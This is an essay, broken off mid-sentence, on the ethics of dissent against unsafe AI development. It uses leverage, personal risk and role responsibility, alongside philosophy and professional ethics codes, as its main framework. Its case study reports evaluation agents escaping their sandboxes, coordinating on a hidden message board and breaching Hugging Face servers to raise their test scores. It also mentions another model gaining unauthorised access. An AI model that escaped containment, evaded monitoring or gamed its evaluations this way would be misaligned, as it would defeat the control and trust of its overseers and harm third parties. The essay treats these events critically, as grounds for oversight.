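# Who should object to unsafe AI development: leverage, personal risk and the duty to dissent

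## The question, the people and the forms of dissent

Dissent against unsafe AI development means objecting, in private or in public, to how a company builds, tests or releases AI systems. Dissenters include engineers and executives at the companies, researchers elsewhere, and ordinary citizens. Their actions range from sending a manager a worried message to handing documents to a regulator. People who object can lose a job, money, a right of residence or their reputation, but silence can leave a dangerous practice in place. The moral question is who must object to an unsafe practice and how much they must risk in doing so.

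One proposed answer is that the duty to object is strongest for people with the most leverage and the least personal risk. *Leverage* is the ability of a person or group to change what a company does by objecting, and *personal risk* is what they stand to lose by doing so. A further consideration is *role responsibility*, the duty that comes with a position such as head of security. These criteria can easily favor different people. A junior engineer may be the only one who has seen a problem, while the executive who could quickly fix it has never heard of it. Knowledge and authority were split between different people in roughly this way at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, in the summer of 2026.

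### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit flaws in software. The models ran as agents (programs that carry out long tasks on a computer without step-by-step instruction) inside sandboxes, which are virtual computers isolated from other systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents used flaws in a shared internal service to reach the internet, exchanged information on an improvised message board, and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for material that would help them score better on the test. OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the episode. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that they counted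 about 700 agents that took part in the attack. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, judges that the breach was serious but its immediate consequences were limited.

Nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack. The important question for a theory of dissent is who knew enough beforehand to object, and the company's own timeline is fairly detailed on this. The first note on the agents' message board dates from 12 May, during a training run. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. Security staff closed one known hole, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. The leaders who handled that response did not know about the board or understand what the traffic between agents meant. By 8 July the agents had a new board, and by 11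 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's machines.

Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. Forlini notes that OpenAI, as a customer, contacted Hugging Face the next day to ask whether the intruder had accessed its data. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

So some people inside the company had seen a warning sign about six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI blames weaknesses in how it escalated such signs. Its summary did not say whether members of the May team pushed for action without success or thought the sign minor and dropped it. One would judge them very differently in the two cases.

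Others probably had some evidence too. An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that related incidents had been happening internally "for a while" and that models under evaluation ran on a system the company did not monitor by default. The people who set up the tests could have known about that gap. OpenAI later estimated that the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

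People outside the company were much worse placed to object. No law obliged OpenAI to disclose the incident. As Booth explains, the new state laws in California and New York cover only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. An academic or a voter can hardly object to a testing practice they have never heard of, so outsiders often can't dissent until someone inside the company speaks up.

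A week after the incident became public, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. They say the company put corporate interests before safety, and it accuses them of mishandling sensitive information (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

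### Blame, and putting things right

The question of who could have known in May is about whom to blame, and those people may not be the ones who should now object to the practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) separates backward-looking responsibility, which is about whether someone is to blame for causing a harm, from forward-looking or remedial responsibility, which is about what someone can be expected to do to repair the harm and prevent it from recurring.

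The political philosopher Iris Marion Young worked out a version of this contrast in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005). Under what she calls the liability model, a person is to blame for a harm if their action is causally connected to it and they acted voluntarily and with adequate knowledge of the situation. Excusable ignorance reduces or removes the blame, so OpenAI's blame under this model depends heavily on whether any ignorance on its part was excusable. In the full technical report, as Forlini quotes it, the company wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The summary OpenAI published the same day says "should have" instead, which comes much closer to admitting a fault than the report's description of a missed chance.

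Under Young's other model, the social connection model, people can bear responsibility for an injustice without being at fault for it. She uses the example of sweatshops. Layers of exporters, contractors and subcontractors stand between a garment worker and the person who buys the shirt, and the American retailer J.C. Penney alone dealt with more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. A manager who has workers beaten is guilty of a crime, but convicting that manager does not settle what the retailers and shoppers ought to do. Young argues that they bear some responsibility too, because their actions contribute to the process that produces the injustice. She compares it to the responsibilities of a teacher or a citizen, which people have without having done anything wrong.

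The liability model can account for most of the responsibility for the Hugging Face incident, because the chain of events can be traced inside one firm. The wider practice looks more like Young's case, since several companies test powerful models under competitive pressure. OpenAI is not the only one to have lost control of a model. According to Booth, its rival Anthropic disclosed in April that an internal deployment of its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access. A professor who had no part in any of this, or a voter who has never used a chatbot, is not to blame for it. On Young's view, however, blameless people can still be responsible, at least if they use, fund, teach or vote in ways that keep the process going.

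Some philosophers think Young separates responsibility from blame too sharply. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* (2014) argues that she found a new ground for holding people responsible and mistook it for a new kind of responsibility. It also argues that her model plays down the culpability of American voters who re-elected George W. Bush during the Iraq war. The first objection has some force. If a person has a duty to help put something right, knows it, and does nothing, it's hard to see why ordinary blame shouldn't follow.

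An account of forward-looking responsibility still needs a rule for assigning it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as open controversies whether it should go to those who caused the harm or to those most able to prevent the next one, and how fairness bears on the choice. The proposal about leverage and personal risk is one attempt at a rule. It puts those most able to prevent the harm first, and it addresses fairness by considering what they would risk by objecting.

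### Required, permitted and beyond duty

If dissent is a duty, it is required and not merely good. Philosophers long sorted acts into the obligatory, the permitted and the forbidden. In 1958 J. O. Urmson pointed to acts that fit none of these classes, such as a soldier throwing himself on a live grenade to save others. The act is admirable, but nobody could have blamed him for not doing it. Such acts are *supererogatory*, meaning good to do but not required. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) notes that, on a typical definition, the act must go beyond duty and involve great sacrifice or risk for the person who does it, though philosophers dispute whether the sacrifice is essential.

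Whistleblowing, an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, is hard to place in this scheme. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, observes that people often think it needs justification, which suggests that there is at least some moral reason against it. Employers also demote, bully and fire whistleblowers, and some whistleblowers go to prison. Boot asks whether these risks make whistleblowing supererogatory, meaning good but not required.

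Disclosures could fall into every moral class. Publishing a working exploit before anyone has fixed the flaw would normally be forbidden. Telling the security team about the same flaw is close to obligatory for an engineer who works on the system, and many people would call it heroic for that engineer to tell a regulator if doing so would end their career. Dissent has no single moral status, and the status of a given act seems to depend on who performs it.

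That last idea has an old difficulty. Some philosophers have tried to treat supererogation as a personal duty that binds one individual and not others. The reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that either the person's own judgement makes it a duty, or some general characteristic places the duty on people of that kind. The proposal takes the second option. High leverage and low personal risk are meant to be the characteristic, so a public objection could be required of a wealthy chief scientist but supererogatory for a new recruit whose visa depends on the job.

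### From a quiet word to disclosure

The forms of dissent run, very roughly, from the mildest to the costliest:

1. Internal objection: telling a colleague, a manager or a safety committee that something is wrong. This is usually the cheapest form, but many workers don't find it easy. In the survey of software workers in *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), 25% of respondents did not feel empowered to intervene when they noticed ethical problems in their employer's software, and 19% were unsure whether more senior colleagues would consider their concerns. The results also suggest a feedback loop, in which employees whose concerns go nowhere speak up less.
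2. Refusal of a task: staying in the job but declining to run the test or write the code. A manager can't overlook a refusal, though the manager can often hand the work to someone else.
3. A signed letter: a joint statement with names attached, addressed to the company's leaders, a government or the public.
4. Resignation, which ends the salary and, just as importantly, ends access to what is going on inside.
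5. Disclosure: passing information to a regulator, a legislator, a journalist or some other outsider who can act on it. Here the risks include legal ones.

The order is only a rule of thumb. Signing a letter with a thousand other people may hurt someone less than refusing alone, and lawfully reporting to a regulator may hurt them less than giving up a career.

When people disclose information, whom they tell matters as much as whether they speak. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes a classroom exercise in which Alice and Bob exchange encrypted messages and students work out that an eavesdropper, Eve, can read them. Asked whom they should tell, the students first chose Alice and Bob. The mathematics stayed the same, but the students changed their answer as they learned more about the people involved. They switched to helping Eve when they learned that she worked for a law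 enforcement agency that suspected the pair of a crime. They switched back when they learned that the agency's country had a questionable human rights record and that Alice and Bob might be political dissidents. Someone who knows of a flaw in an AI company's safeguards has a similar problem, since the same facts could help a regulator or an attacker.

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970) supplied the standard vocabulary for the choice between staying and leaving. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (*exit*) or speak up and try to repair it (*voice*), and loyalty can incline them to stay and try to change it. In these terms, internal objection, refusal and letters are voice, and resignation is exit. Disclosure is voice aimed at outsiders, and it often ends with the employer forcing the person out. Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*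 states that people who leave cease to be complicit in what the group does and may send a signal that prompts it to change, while voice is often more difficult and stressful.

People who leave an organisation may not notice that their exit can weaken dissent among those who stay. Hirschman observed that voice can be "fatally weakened" when an organisation's most valuable members go. If the employees who worry most about safety are the first to resign from an AI company, the ones who remain will object less. In his account, emigrants to America mostly left without any thought of improving the communities behind them, whereas groups that withdrew conspicuously came closer to voice. An engineer who publishes the reasons for resigning combines exit and voice, giving up access in order to be heard, while one who cites "personal reasons" resembles the emigrants.

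### Three groups with something to answer for

A *frontier company* trains the most capable AI models, and its *host country* is the country where it is based and whose law it must obey. Three groups may have a strong duty to object to what such companies do.

Senior staff are the executives, research leaders and leading scientists whose objections a company would struggle to ignore. They can often halt a test or delay a release, or at least be heard by someone who can. Many are rich enough to live without the job. The question also applies to junior staff, but they generally have less leverage and more to lose.

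Some of the best-funded researchers in the world work for the companies, and they count here as staff, however large their salaries or computing budgets. The second group, "well-funded researchers", consists of people outside the companies who have tenure, large grants or a post at an endowed institute, so no frontier company can dismiss them. They may still depend on the companies for data. METR and Redwood could study the Hugging Face incident in depth because OpenAI gave them some 1,300 agent transcripts, and most outsiders have no comparable data.

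The third group is the citizens of host countries. One voter has almost no leverage, but voters together choose the legislators who write the laws that frontier companies must obey. In a democracy, a citizen risks very little by writing to a legislator. The groups overlap, since a senior scientist at OpenAI may also be an American citizen.

### What a person must believe before objecting

All of this assumes that a practice is unsafe, and informed people disagree about that, even when looking at the same events. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Booth that the Hugging Face incident was a wake-up call about losing control of powerful AI systems. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety contractor at OpenAI, stressed the more mundane point that sandboxes are notoriously insecure and that this one was never truly sealed, because it had a connection to a download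 service. Nolan reported that several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed the "critical" threshold at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development, and that OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. Even most signers of "Pacing the Frontier" did not want a pause, according to a policy expert who had talked to many of them.

A duty to object therefore can't wait until the danger is proven, because proof may come only with the accident. But strong feeling isn't enough. A sensible condition is that the person has made some effort to investigate and that their belief is reasonable on the evidence. Oxford University Press's *Whistleblowing* includes a similar condition in its definition of a whistleblower as someone who "justifiably believes" that there is serious wrongdoing. Under this condition, a person can be right to object and still be mistaken about the danger. Likewise,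 someone who has looked carefully and concluded that the practice is safe has no duty to protest against it, whatever their colleagues think. Someone who avoids looking has a weaker excuse, especially if looking was part of their job.

How much evidence a person needs presumably depends on the form of dissent. A question in a meeting needs only a suspicion, but a public accusation can damage innocent people and should rest on much more evidence. The OpenAI team that noticed forbidden internet access in late May surely had grounds to send the head of security an insistent message, but that observation alone probably did not justify going to a newspaper.

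## How leverage creates a duty to object

A reasonable suspicion is grounds for objecting, but it doesn't explain why people with power should have the strongest duty to object. People aren't always obliged to help just because they can. Wood (2012), in *The Case for Leverage-Based Corporate Human Rights Responsibility*, repeats Lord Macaulay's example of a surgeon in Calcutta who could save a stranger's life by taking a train to Meerut. The surgeon need not go, but most people would expect the same surgeon to help a passenger who collapsed in front of them on the platform. Anyone who argues that leverage creates a duty has to explain why the two cases differ.

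### Power to help as a ground of duty

On a crowded beach, the strongest swimmer seems to have the greatest responsibility to save a drowning child, whoever let the child swim out. *The Capacity to Aid* (Ballivian, 2019) uses this case to illustrate the *capacity principle*, which assigns responsibility for remedying a problem according to each person's capacity to do so. In "Distributing Responsibilities" (2001), David Miller found that the principle blends two factors "which may not always point in the same direction": how effectively a person can help and how much they would risk or sacrifice by helping. The strongest swimmer may have a weak heart, and the engineer at an AI company who can describe a flaw most convincingly may have a visa that depends on the job. The proposal about leverage and personal risk treats the two factors separately, but it needs a way to weigh them.

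According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Justice*, Miller's theory treats the capacity to help as one of six connections that can make one person responsible for helping another. The others are moral responsibility for the other's condition, responsibility for the outcome, a causal role in it, benefit from it, and ties of community. A research director who approved an unsafe test, owns shares in the company and could cancel the next test has several of these connections. A tenured professor with equal influence over the company might have only the capacity to help. Both could have a duty to object, but the director's duty has more grounds.

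Brooks, in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, objects that Miller's theory may let states that caused suffering escape the duty to remedy it, and that no international mechanism makes the responsible states act. Similarly, if everyone in a company comes to see safety as the job of whoever is best able to protest, the executives who chose the unsafe practice may feel free to continue until somebody protests. The theory can avoid this result by holding that the staff's duty to object doesn't replace the executives' duty to stop. But it can't make anyone act, and in most companies nobody enforces a duty to object.

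Iris Marion Young also gave power a special place in her social connection model. In *Responsibility and Global Justice* she reports Onora O'Neill's view that people who can do more about the conditions that make others vulnerable have greater obligations. She agreed that power to influence a process affects how much responsibility a person bears, but left the other factors for later work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the four "parameters" that she eventually settled on:

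- *Power*: people should concentrate on the processes they are best able to change. This might mean focusing on a few key players who can also influence others.
- *Privilege*: people with money and choices can absorb the cost of change more easily. A middle-class shopper can switch clothing brands, while someone on the minimum wage may not be able to.
- *Interest*: the victims of an injustice have a strong interest in ending it, so they share the responsibility to speak out, unless that would take extraordinary sacrifice.
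- *Collective ability*: unions, student associations, faith groups and groups of stockholders can already coordinate their members, so it often makes sense to work through them.

Power and privilege correspond fairly closely to leverage and low personal risk, but interest and collective ability are additional considerations. Hugging Face had an obvious interest in better containment, although it had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. Collective ability suggests that an employee with little individual power should look for an organisation to work with before deciding that nothing can be done.

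Young offered the parameters as aids to judgement, with no formula for combining them, and she meant them for people who take part in the unjust process. Limiting them to participants seems too narrow. Suppose a retired official with no connection to AI could stop a dangerous test with one phone call. It would be odd to say the official had no duty to call merely because they had never used or funded the technology.

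### Leverage in business and human rights

Wood's account covers both the official and the insider. It grew out of a dispute about what companies owe to people whose rights their business partners violate. John Ruggie, the UN's special representative on business and human rights, distinguished a company's *impact* from its *leverage*. Impact is the harm that the company's own activities or relationships cause, and leverage is its influence over others who cause harm or could prevent it. Ruggie at first rejected leverage as a source of responsibility because accepting it would mean assuming that "can implies ought".

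Wood accepts part of this. If power were enough, a prosperous Canadian company with no business in Cambodia would have to help Cambodian children simply because it could. So Wood holds that leverage creates a responsibility only under four conditions:

1. There is a morally significant connection, either to the people involved or between the threatened interest and the company's own business. A Norwegian oil company in Nigeria need not protest a death sentence in a Nigerian state where it does no business, if it has no relationship with the parties and the case has nothing to do with oil.
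2. The company is able to make an appreciable contribution, alone or with others. It need not have a high chance of solving the problem by itself.
3. It can do so at an acceptable cost, which Wood takes to be modest but higher for companies with closer connections.
4. The threat to human rights is substantial.

An existing connection makes the other conditions less strict. A stranger has a duty of rescue only if the danger is urgent, the stranger has the skill and opportunity to help, and helping requires little sacrifice. A company with an existing connection must accept a somewhat greater sacrifice, even when the threat is less drastic and the result less certain. The surgeon has a duty to the passenger who collapses on the platform because urgency and presence create a connection, and nothing comparable links the surgeon to the patient in Meerut. Employees of a frontier company are already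 connected to what it builds, so they need not wait for an emergency before objecting.

Wood also says that a company must make a reasonable attempt to influence others, but does not fail in its duty merely because they refuse to change. The same should hold for an employee who makes a good case to the right people but fails to persuade them, at least until new evidence or a new opportunity arises.

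The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which Ruggie submitted and the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, moved some way toward this position. Under them, a company that causes an abuse must stop it, and a company that contributes to one must end its contribution and use its leverage to reduce the remaining harm. Even a company that has contributed nothing must use whatever leverage it has if a business relationship links its operations, products or services directly to the abuse. If it has no leverage, it should try to gain some, for example by working with others. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, weighing the harm that leaving might do.

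An employee could follow much the same order, first arguing, then finding allies, and then considering resignation. But the comparison between companies and people is imperfect. Wood thinks a company must close if that is the only way it can avoid causing abuses, because a corporation has no right to life, and no one would reason that way about a person. Contributing to a danger also differs from having leverage over it. An engineer who runs an unsafe test contributes to the danger and so has a duty to stop, whether or not stopping would influence anyone. Leverage adds a duty to try to change what other people do, which can apply even to colleagues who had no part in the test.

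### Where leverage comes from

An objection changes a decision if it reaches someone who can decide, that person believes it, and the belief, or the pressure behind the objection, is enough to change their mind. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has an even chance of success and that an unsafe practice would certainly continue if nobody objected. The objection then has a one in eight chance of stopping the practice, and the objector's leverage is this reduction in the chance that it continues. Different sources of leverage help at different steps.

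Formal authority is the most direct form of leverage. An executive who must approve a test can stop it by withholding approval, without persuading anybody. But authority doesn't help someone who doesn't know there is anything to stop, as was the case for the OpenAI leaders who handled the July crash. It also fails when a superior overrules the decision or subordinates quietly ignore it.

Even a junior employee can have some leverage through inside information, because it can change what the decision-maker believes. A warning has no such effect if it never leaves the team that first noticed the problem, or if it reaches a manager who can't interpret it or who already knows of the danger and has decided to accept it. Once the information has reached the right person, much of the leverage passes to them, along with much of the duty to object.

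People with scarce skills can set a company back if it ignores their objections. If a company needs a particular researcher to finish a model, that researcher's refusal could delay the model by months. The threat is weaker if the company has a replacement ready or doesn't believe the researcher will leave. It is also weaker once the model is finished, because the company keeps the model even if the researcher leaves.

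Public credibility gives a person leverage from outside the company. A famous scientist who calls a practice dangerous may persuade legislators or customers, and the company may then change course to avoid regulation or lost sales. This route is slow, and it often fails when equally credible experts disagree in public. A scientist who raises several false alarms will also find it harder to be heard when the danger is real.

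A group can have leverage even when none of its members has any alone. Wood discusses a case in which the patrons of a bar watched a rape and did nothing. Even if no patron could have stopped the rape alone, each had a responsibility to try to get the others to act. Young similarly thought that people can discharge their responsibility for structural injustice only by joining with others. When collective action fails, it is usually because everyone waits for someone else to begin. A large group may also agree that something is wrong without agreeing on what the company should do about it.

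### How much power technical staff have

*Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings commentary by a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade, argues that AI researchers may be the most powerful workforce in modern history. An accomplished technologist had told the investor that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That number had since grown, but standout researchers could still receive $5 million or more a year, and losing them could be fatal to a lab. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, the staff threatened to leave en masse, and he got his job back.

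According to the same commentary, employees' leverage is limited. Company leaders control the training budgets, which can run to billions of dollars for one model. There may be no employee who can stop a release alone, and when people resign, others take their places, often with similar ideas.

Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, also attributes the bargaining power of AI researchers and engineers to high demand and limited supply, and cites the Google employees who pressed the company in 2018 to withdraw from Project Maven, a US military project. But Reis finds signs that large AI companies are doing more military work with less opposition from their staff. This could mean that staff have lost power, or equally that fewer of them object to the work.

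Studies of software workers in general are less encouraging. In *It's about power* (2023), David Gray Widder and colleagues collected ethical concerns from 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether a whole industry should exist. Even relatively powerful engineers often lacked the power to resolve their concerns, and their own insecurity and their employers' incentives held them back. The survey in *Who Speaks for Ethics?* found similar doubts two years later.

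These findings are compatible if leverage is very unequal, as it probably is. The few people who can improve a frontier model have a much stronger bargaining position than the average developer. Still, the optimistic evidence comes largely from one investor's impressions and private conversations, while the surveys record what workers feel they can do. People who have never tried to use their power may underestimate it, and highly paid researchers may overestimate theirs. Those researchers may also lose leverage as AI systems take over more of the research, because companies will need the cooperation of fewer people.

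### "Someone else will do it"

Perhaps the most familiar reason for going along with a bad practice is that refusing would change nothing. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist with small children who could get a job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he turns the job down, it will go to a chemist without such scruples who will probably pursue the research with more zeal. If only the consequences count, George should apparently take the job. Williams thought this reasoning ignores George's integrity, because it treats the convictions he has built his life around as one more consideration that others can outweigh.

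Integrity may well give George a good reason to refuse, but that reason does not depend on his leverage. If the other chemist would do everything George would have done, and more, George's refusal does not reduce the danger.

Jonathan Glover's "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975) deals with a related excuse, that one person's share of a harm is too small to matter. In Glover's example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from each of a hundred bowls. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that a share too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the total harm. By the same reasoning, one signature among 1,200 counts for something even if nobody would have missed it. The argument doesn't show that George's refusal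 would make a difference, since his replacement would contribute everything he would have.

One weakness of the replaceability argument is that it is about doing the work, and objecting is a separate act. A company can easily find someone else to run a test, but the new person may not raise the alarm about it, and a manager who has just lost one objector may prefer to hire somebody with fewer doubts. The value of objecting therefore depends on who else would object. If ten colleagues have already told the head of security about a fault, another message adds little, but one message could be decisive if everyone has stayed silent because they assume a colleague has reported it.

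Replacing someone also takes time, especially if they have rare skills. A resignation that delays an unsafe test by three months makes a difference if somebody uses those months to repair the sandbox. There is strong reason to expect little from the resignation of an easily replaced worker, but being replaceable is a weak excuse for not objecting at all.

### Penalising influence

If duties grow with power, people can avoid them by staying weak. Ruggie warned that basing responsibility on capacity invites "undesirable strategic gaming", though Wood thinks Ruggie may have overstated the danger. An ambitious manager might arrange not to hear about safety problems, and a researcher might turn down a seat on the safety committee. A colleague who worked for years to gain influence, perhaps to make the company safer, would then have a heavier duty than either of them.

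The philosopher Tom Sorell, on whom Wood draws, similarly argues that a huge company that falls on hard times keeps its obligations, though it becomes less able to fulfil them. If obligations depended on wealth and power, the company would lose them along with its profits. Under the Guiding Principles, a company that lacks leverage should try to get some. By the same reasoning, the manager who avoids bad news is answerable for what an ordinary effort would have revealed, and the researcher who arranged to lack influence can't use that as an excuse.

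The complaint about burdens is harder to dismiss. Hardly anyone thinks it unfair that people who learn first aid are obliged to help at more accidents, but helping at an accident rarely ends a career. Senior positions usually bring money and authority that make up for the extra duty. Where they don't, the extra duty is unfair, and the limit on how much people must sacrifice has to account for that. Someone who declined to join a frontier company because they thought it unsafe has less leverage as a result, but unlike the evasive manager, they have already acted on their concern.

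### Whether staff have the right to steer

If a few hundred unelected researchers can force an AI company to change course by threatening to quit, they may end up settling questions that belong to the public. Ruggie had a similar worry that a large firm in a small, poor country could find itself performing governmental functions while "lacking democratic legitimacy". Wood replies that the required connection limits the duty, and that states keep their own duties whatever companies do. By this standard, AI staff have good standing to object to how their company tests its models, but no special standing on tax policy.

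Reis offers a bolder defence, arguing that governments often have an incentive to rely on powerful companies instead of constraining them. Reis concludes that regulation alone won't make AI development responsible and that workers should act to complement it. If Reis is right, staff who stay silent often leave the decision to executives, who are also unelected, rather than to voters.

That doesn't show that staff will use their power well. The OpenAI employees who brought Altman back in 2023 overturned a decision by the board, which had formal authority over the chief executive. Staff are likely to press for speed as well as caution, particularly if they own shares. The Brookings commentary suggests giving them a recognised role through an elected board representative or a works council (a body of employees that advises executives). Either would make staff influence more orderly, but would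 still represent employees and not the public.

The strength of the legitimacy objection depends on how staff use their leverage. An employee who gives evidence to a regulator or an argument to a manager helps them decide well and leaves the decision with them. A threat to withdraw scarce labour works whether or not the argument behind it is good. Employees are entitled to refuse work they think is dangerous, but the objection gets stronger the more they rely on bargaining power and the further their demands reach beyond their own work. It is weak against an engineer who won't run a test until someone is monitoring it, or against the signers of "Pacing the Frontier", who asked an elected government for help and did not threaten to stop work if it refused.

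## What a job adds to the duty

An engineer with little power over a company may still have a duty to check that someone is monitoring a test, because checking is part of the job. This role responsibility doesn't depend on leverage. It can strengthen the duty to object, but a job also brings duties of loyalty and confidentiality that count against objecting.

### The ship's captain

In *Responsibility*, Deborah Johnson quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's story about a sea captain and explains the four meanings of "responsible" that Hart drew from it. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone on board (role responsibility). He got drunk every night and so was responsible for the loss of the ship (causal responsibility), though he blamed the winter storms. Doctors judged him sane enough to answer for his actions (capacity responsibility), and the courts held him criminally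 and civilly responsible (liability responsibility).

The captain's role gave him duties long before the ship was in danger, including a duty to stay sober enough to notice a storm. A passenger who saw him drunk should probably have told another officer, but no passenger had to visit the bridge every night to check. Leverage gives people a reason to act on what they already know, and a role can also require them to find things out. Johnson's example is a bank's night guard who forgets to check that a door is locked and so lets in a burglar. The guard is to blame, but a stranger who walked past the same door is not. Similarly, an employee whose job is to review a test's logs can't plead ignorance of something in them because they never opened them.

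A company can't create such a duty just by naming it in a job description. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) build on Hart and propose that a role responsibility should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties. It isn't achievable for a human to take over instantly from a self-driving car. Nor would it be achievable for one researcher to contain hundreds of agents whose messages the researcher can't read. That researcher should do what is feasible and tell a manager plainly that the rest isn't getting done.

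### Why accepting a post binds people

In "Role Obligations" (1994), Michael Hardimon asks where such duties get their moral force. He defines a role obligation, in a passage quoted by the philosopher A. John Simmons, as a moral requirement that comes with an institutional role and whose content is fixed by the role's function. On what Hardimon calls the standard view, people take on a job's obligations by agreeing to do it, much as they would by making a promise. Hardimon thought this view missed something vital even about jobs people choose, which is that people identify with their roles and come to treat the norms of those roles as reasons of their own. A good doctor doesn't treat patients merely because of a promise to the hospital. Simmons replied in *External Justifications and Institutional Roles* (1996) that a version of the standard view is true, and that this is why it is standard.

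The dispute matters when a contract doesn't mention a duty. Suppose a head of safety, whose contract mentions only writing reports, discovers that agents in a test have reached the internet. If a job's duties come from its function, the head of safety must raise the alarm. If they come from consent, the duties depend on what the person could reasonably have thought they were agreeing to. That presumably includes raising the alarm, because anyone who takes a job with that title would expect it to involve warning people. The two views are more likely to disagree about a "member of technical staff", a title that some AI companies give to both researchers and engineers, because neither the job's function nor what its holder agreed to is very definite.

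Sophia Moreau, in *Morality and Role Obligations*, thinks no single explanation accounts for the duties of every role. That seems right for AI staff. They chose their jobs, other people rely on them to do those jobs, and many identify with the work, so their duties usually have several sources.

### Pushing from inside a role

Zheng (2018), in *What is My Role in Changing the System?*, argues that people should work for change through the roles they already have. Zheng writes about structural injustices such as poverty and racism, which persist even when most people behave decently. The argument extends fairly naturally to an industry where many people's ordinary, well-meaning work together creates a danger.

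In this account, a social role is a set of expectations that other people enforce with rewards and penalties. The expectations never cover every detail, so each person has to form a *role-ideal*, their own idea of what doing the role well involves. Zheng uses this to answer people who say that fixing an injustice isn't their job. A teacher's job is to be a good teacher, and a good teacher asks which courses are missing and which committees need members. A teacher who asks these questions and acts on the answers pushes the boundaries of the role. An engineer who wants to be good at running evaluations would likewise ask what happens if an agent gets out of the sandbox, even if the assigned task is only to produce a score.

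Iris Marion Young based responsibility on a person's causal contribution to an unjust process, which allows people to answer that they contributed nothing. Zheng replies that structures consist of people performing roles, so it does not matter whether one person's performance makes a causal difference. If Zheng is right, being replaceable is an even weaker excuse than it seemed. An engineer who runs unsafe tests is part of the company's unsafe practice while running them, even if someone else might take over later.

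A job also gives people some leverage. A professor can ask to see the dean because professors normally make such requests, and a sympathetic dean can act more easily if the faculty have signed an open letter. Similarly, a head of safety who wants to delay a release has a stronger case if the evaluation team has put its doubts in writing.

People disagree about what doing a role well involves. One engineer may believe that a good engineer ships a useful model before a less careful rival does. Zheng accepts that the theory doesn't settle such disagreements and says that people have to argue them out. So the theory supports a duty to think about safety and discuss it, but a duty to object also requires judging that the practice is unsafe. The theory also makes demands on everyone at once. In *Opting-In*, a thesis on Zheng's model, Fraser (2020) argues that the model justifies stronger claims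 on people in roles they chose than on people in roles they didn't. Engineers at a frontier company would then face stronger claims than people who are citizens of its host country by birth.

### Loyalty, confidentiality and obedience

Employees have usually promised to keep the company's secrets and to accept reasonable direction from managers, and these promises have moral weight. Confidentiality protects users' data and, at an AI company, details of security flaws that attackers could use. Managers may know that another team has already fixed the fault an engineer is worried about. A company where every engineer reopened every decision would get little done and might be no safer.

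Moreau explains how such obligations can be genuine even when other considerations outweigh them. An outweighed obligation may leave a "remainder", something the person still owes. For example, an employee who rightly tells a regulator about a dangerous test should still leave out unrelated trade secrets. Moreau adds that some obligations that institutions claim people have are not moral obligations, because a genuine one must be consistent with respect for everyone's life as equally valuable. By this test, staff could have a moral obligation to take security flaws to the security team first, but not an obligation never to tell anyone about a fault that could kill people.

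Some apparent conflicts come from badly designed jobs. Porter and colleagues say nobody should give an engineer a deadline that conflicts with the duty to make the product acceptably safe. If a manager sets one anyway, the engineer should say the deadline and the safety work are incompatible, and put safety first if the manager won't choose between them.

Loyalty can also favor dissent. Zheng describes a whistleblower at the US National Security Agency who seems to betray the role but claims to be acting on the principles the agency is sworn to protect. An employee who asks a frontier company to keep its published safety commitments can make a similar claim. Employer and employee may disagree about what the role was. One of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October said that talking to the outside evaluator METR was the job.

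### What the engineering and computing codes require

The ethics codes of three U.S.-based societies all put the public's safety above the employer's wishes, but they differ on when a member must speak and to whom.

The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) requires engineers to put public safety first. If someone overrules their judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property, they must notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority. The engineers who advised against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 were in roughly this position. Engineers must also refuse to sign plans that don't meet engineering standards, and if the employer insists, they must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project. The code also requires them to be faithful agents of their employers and to keep information confidential unless the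 law or the code permits disclosure.

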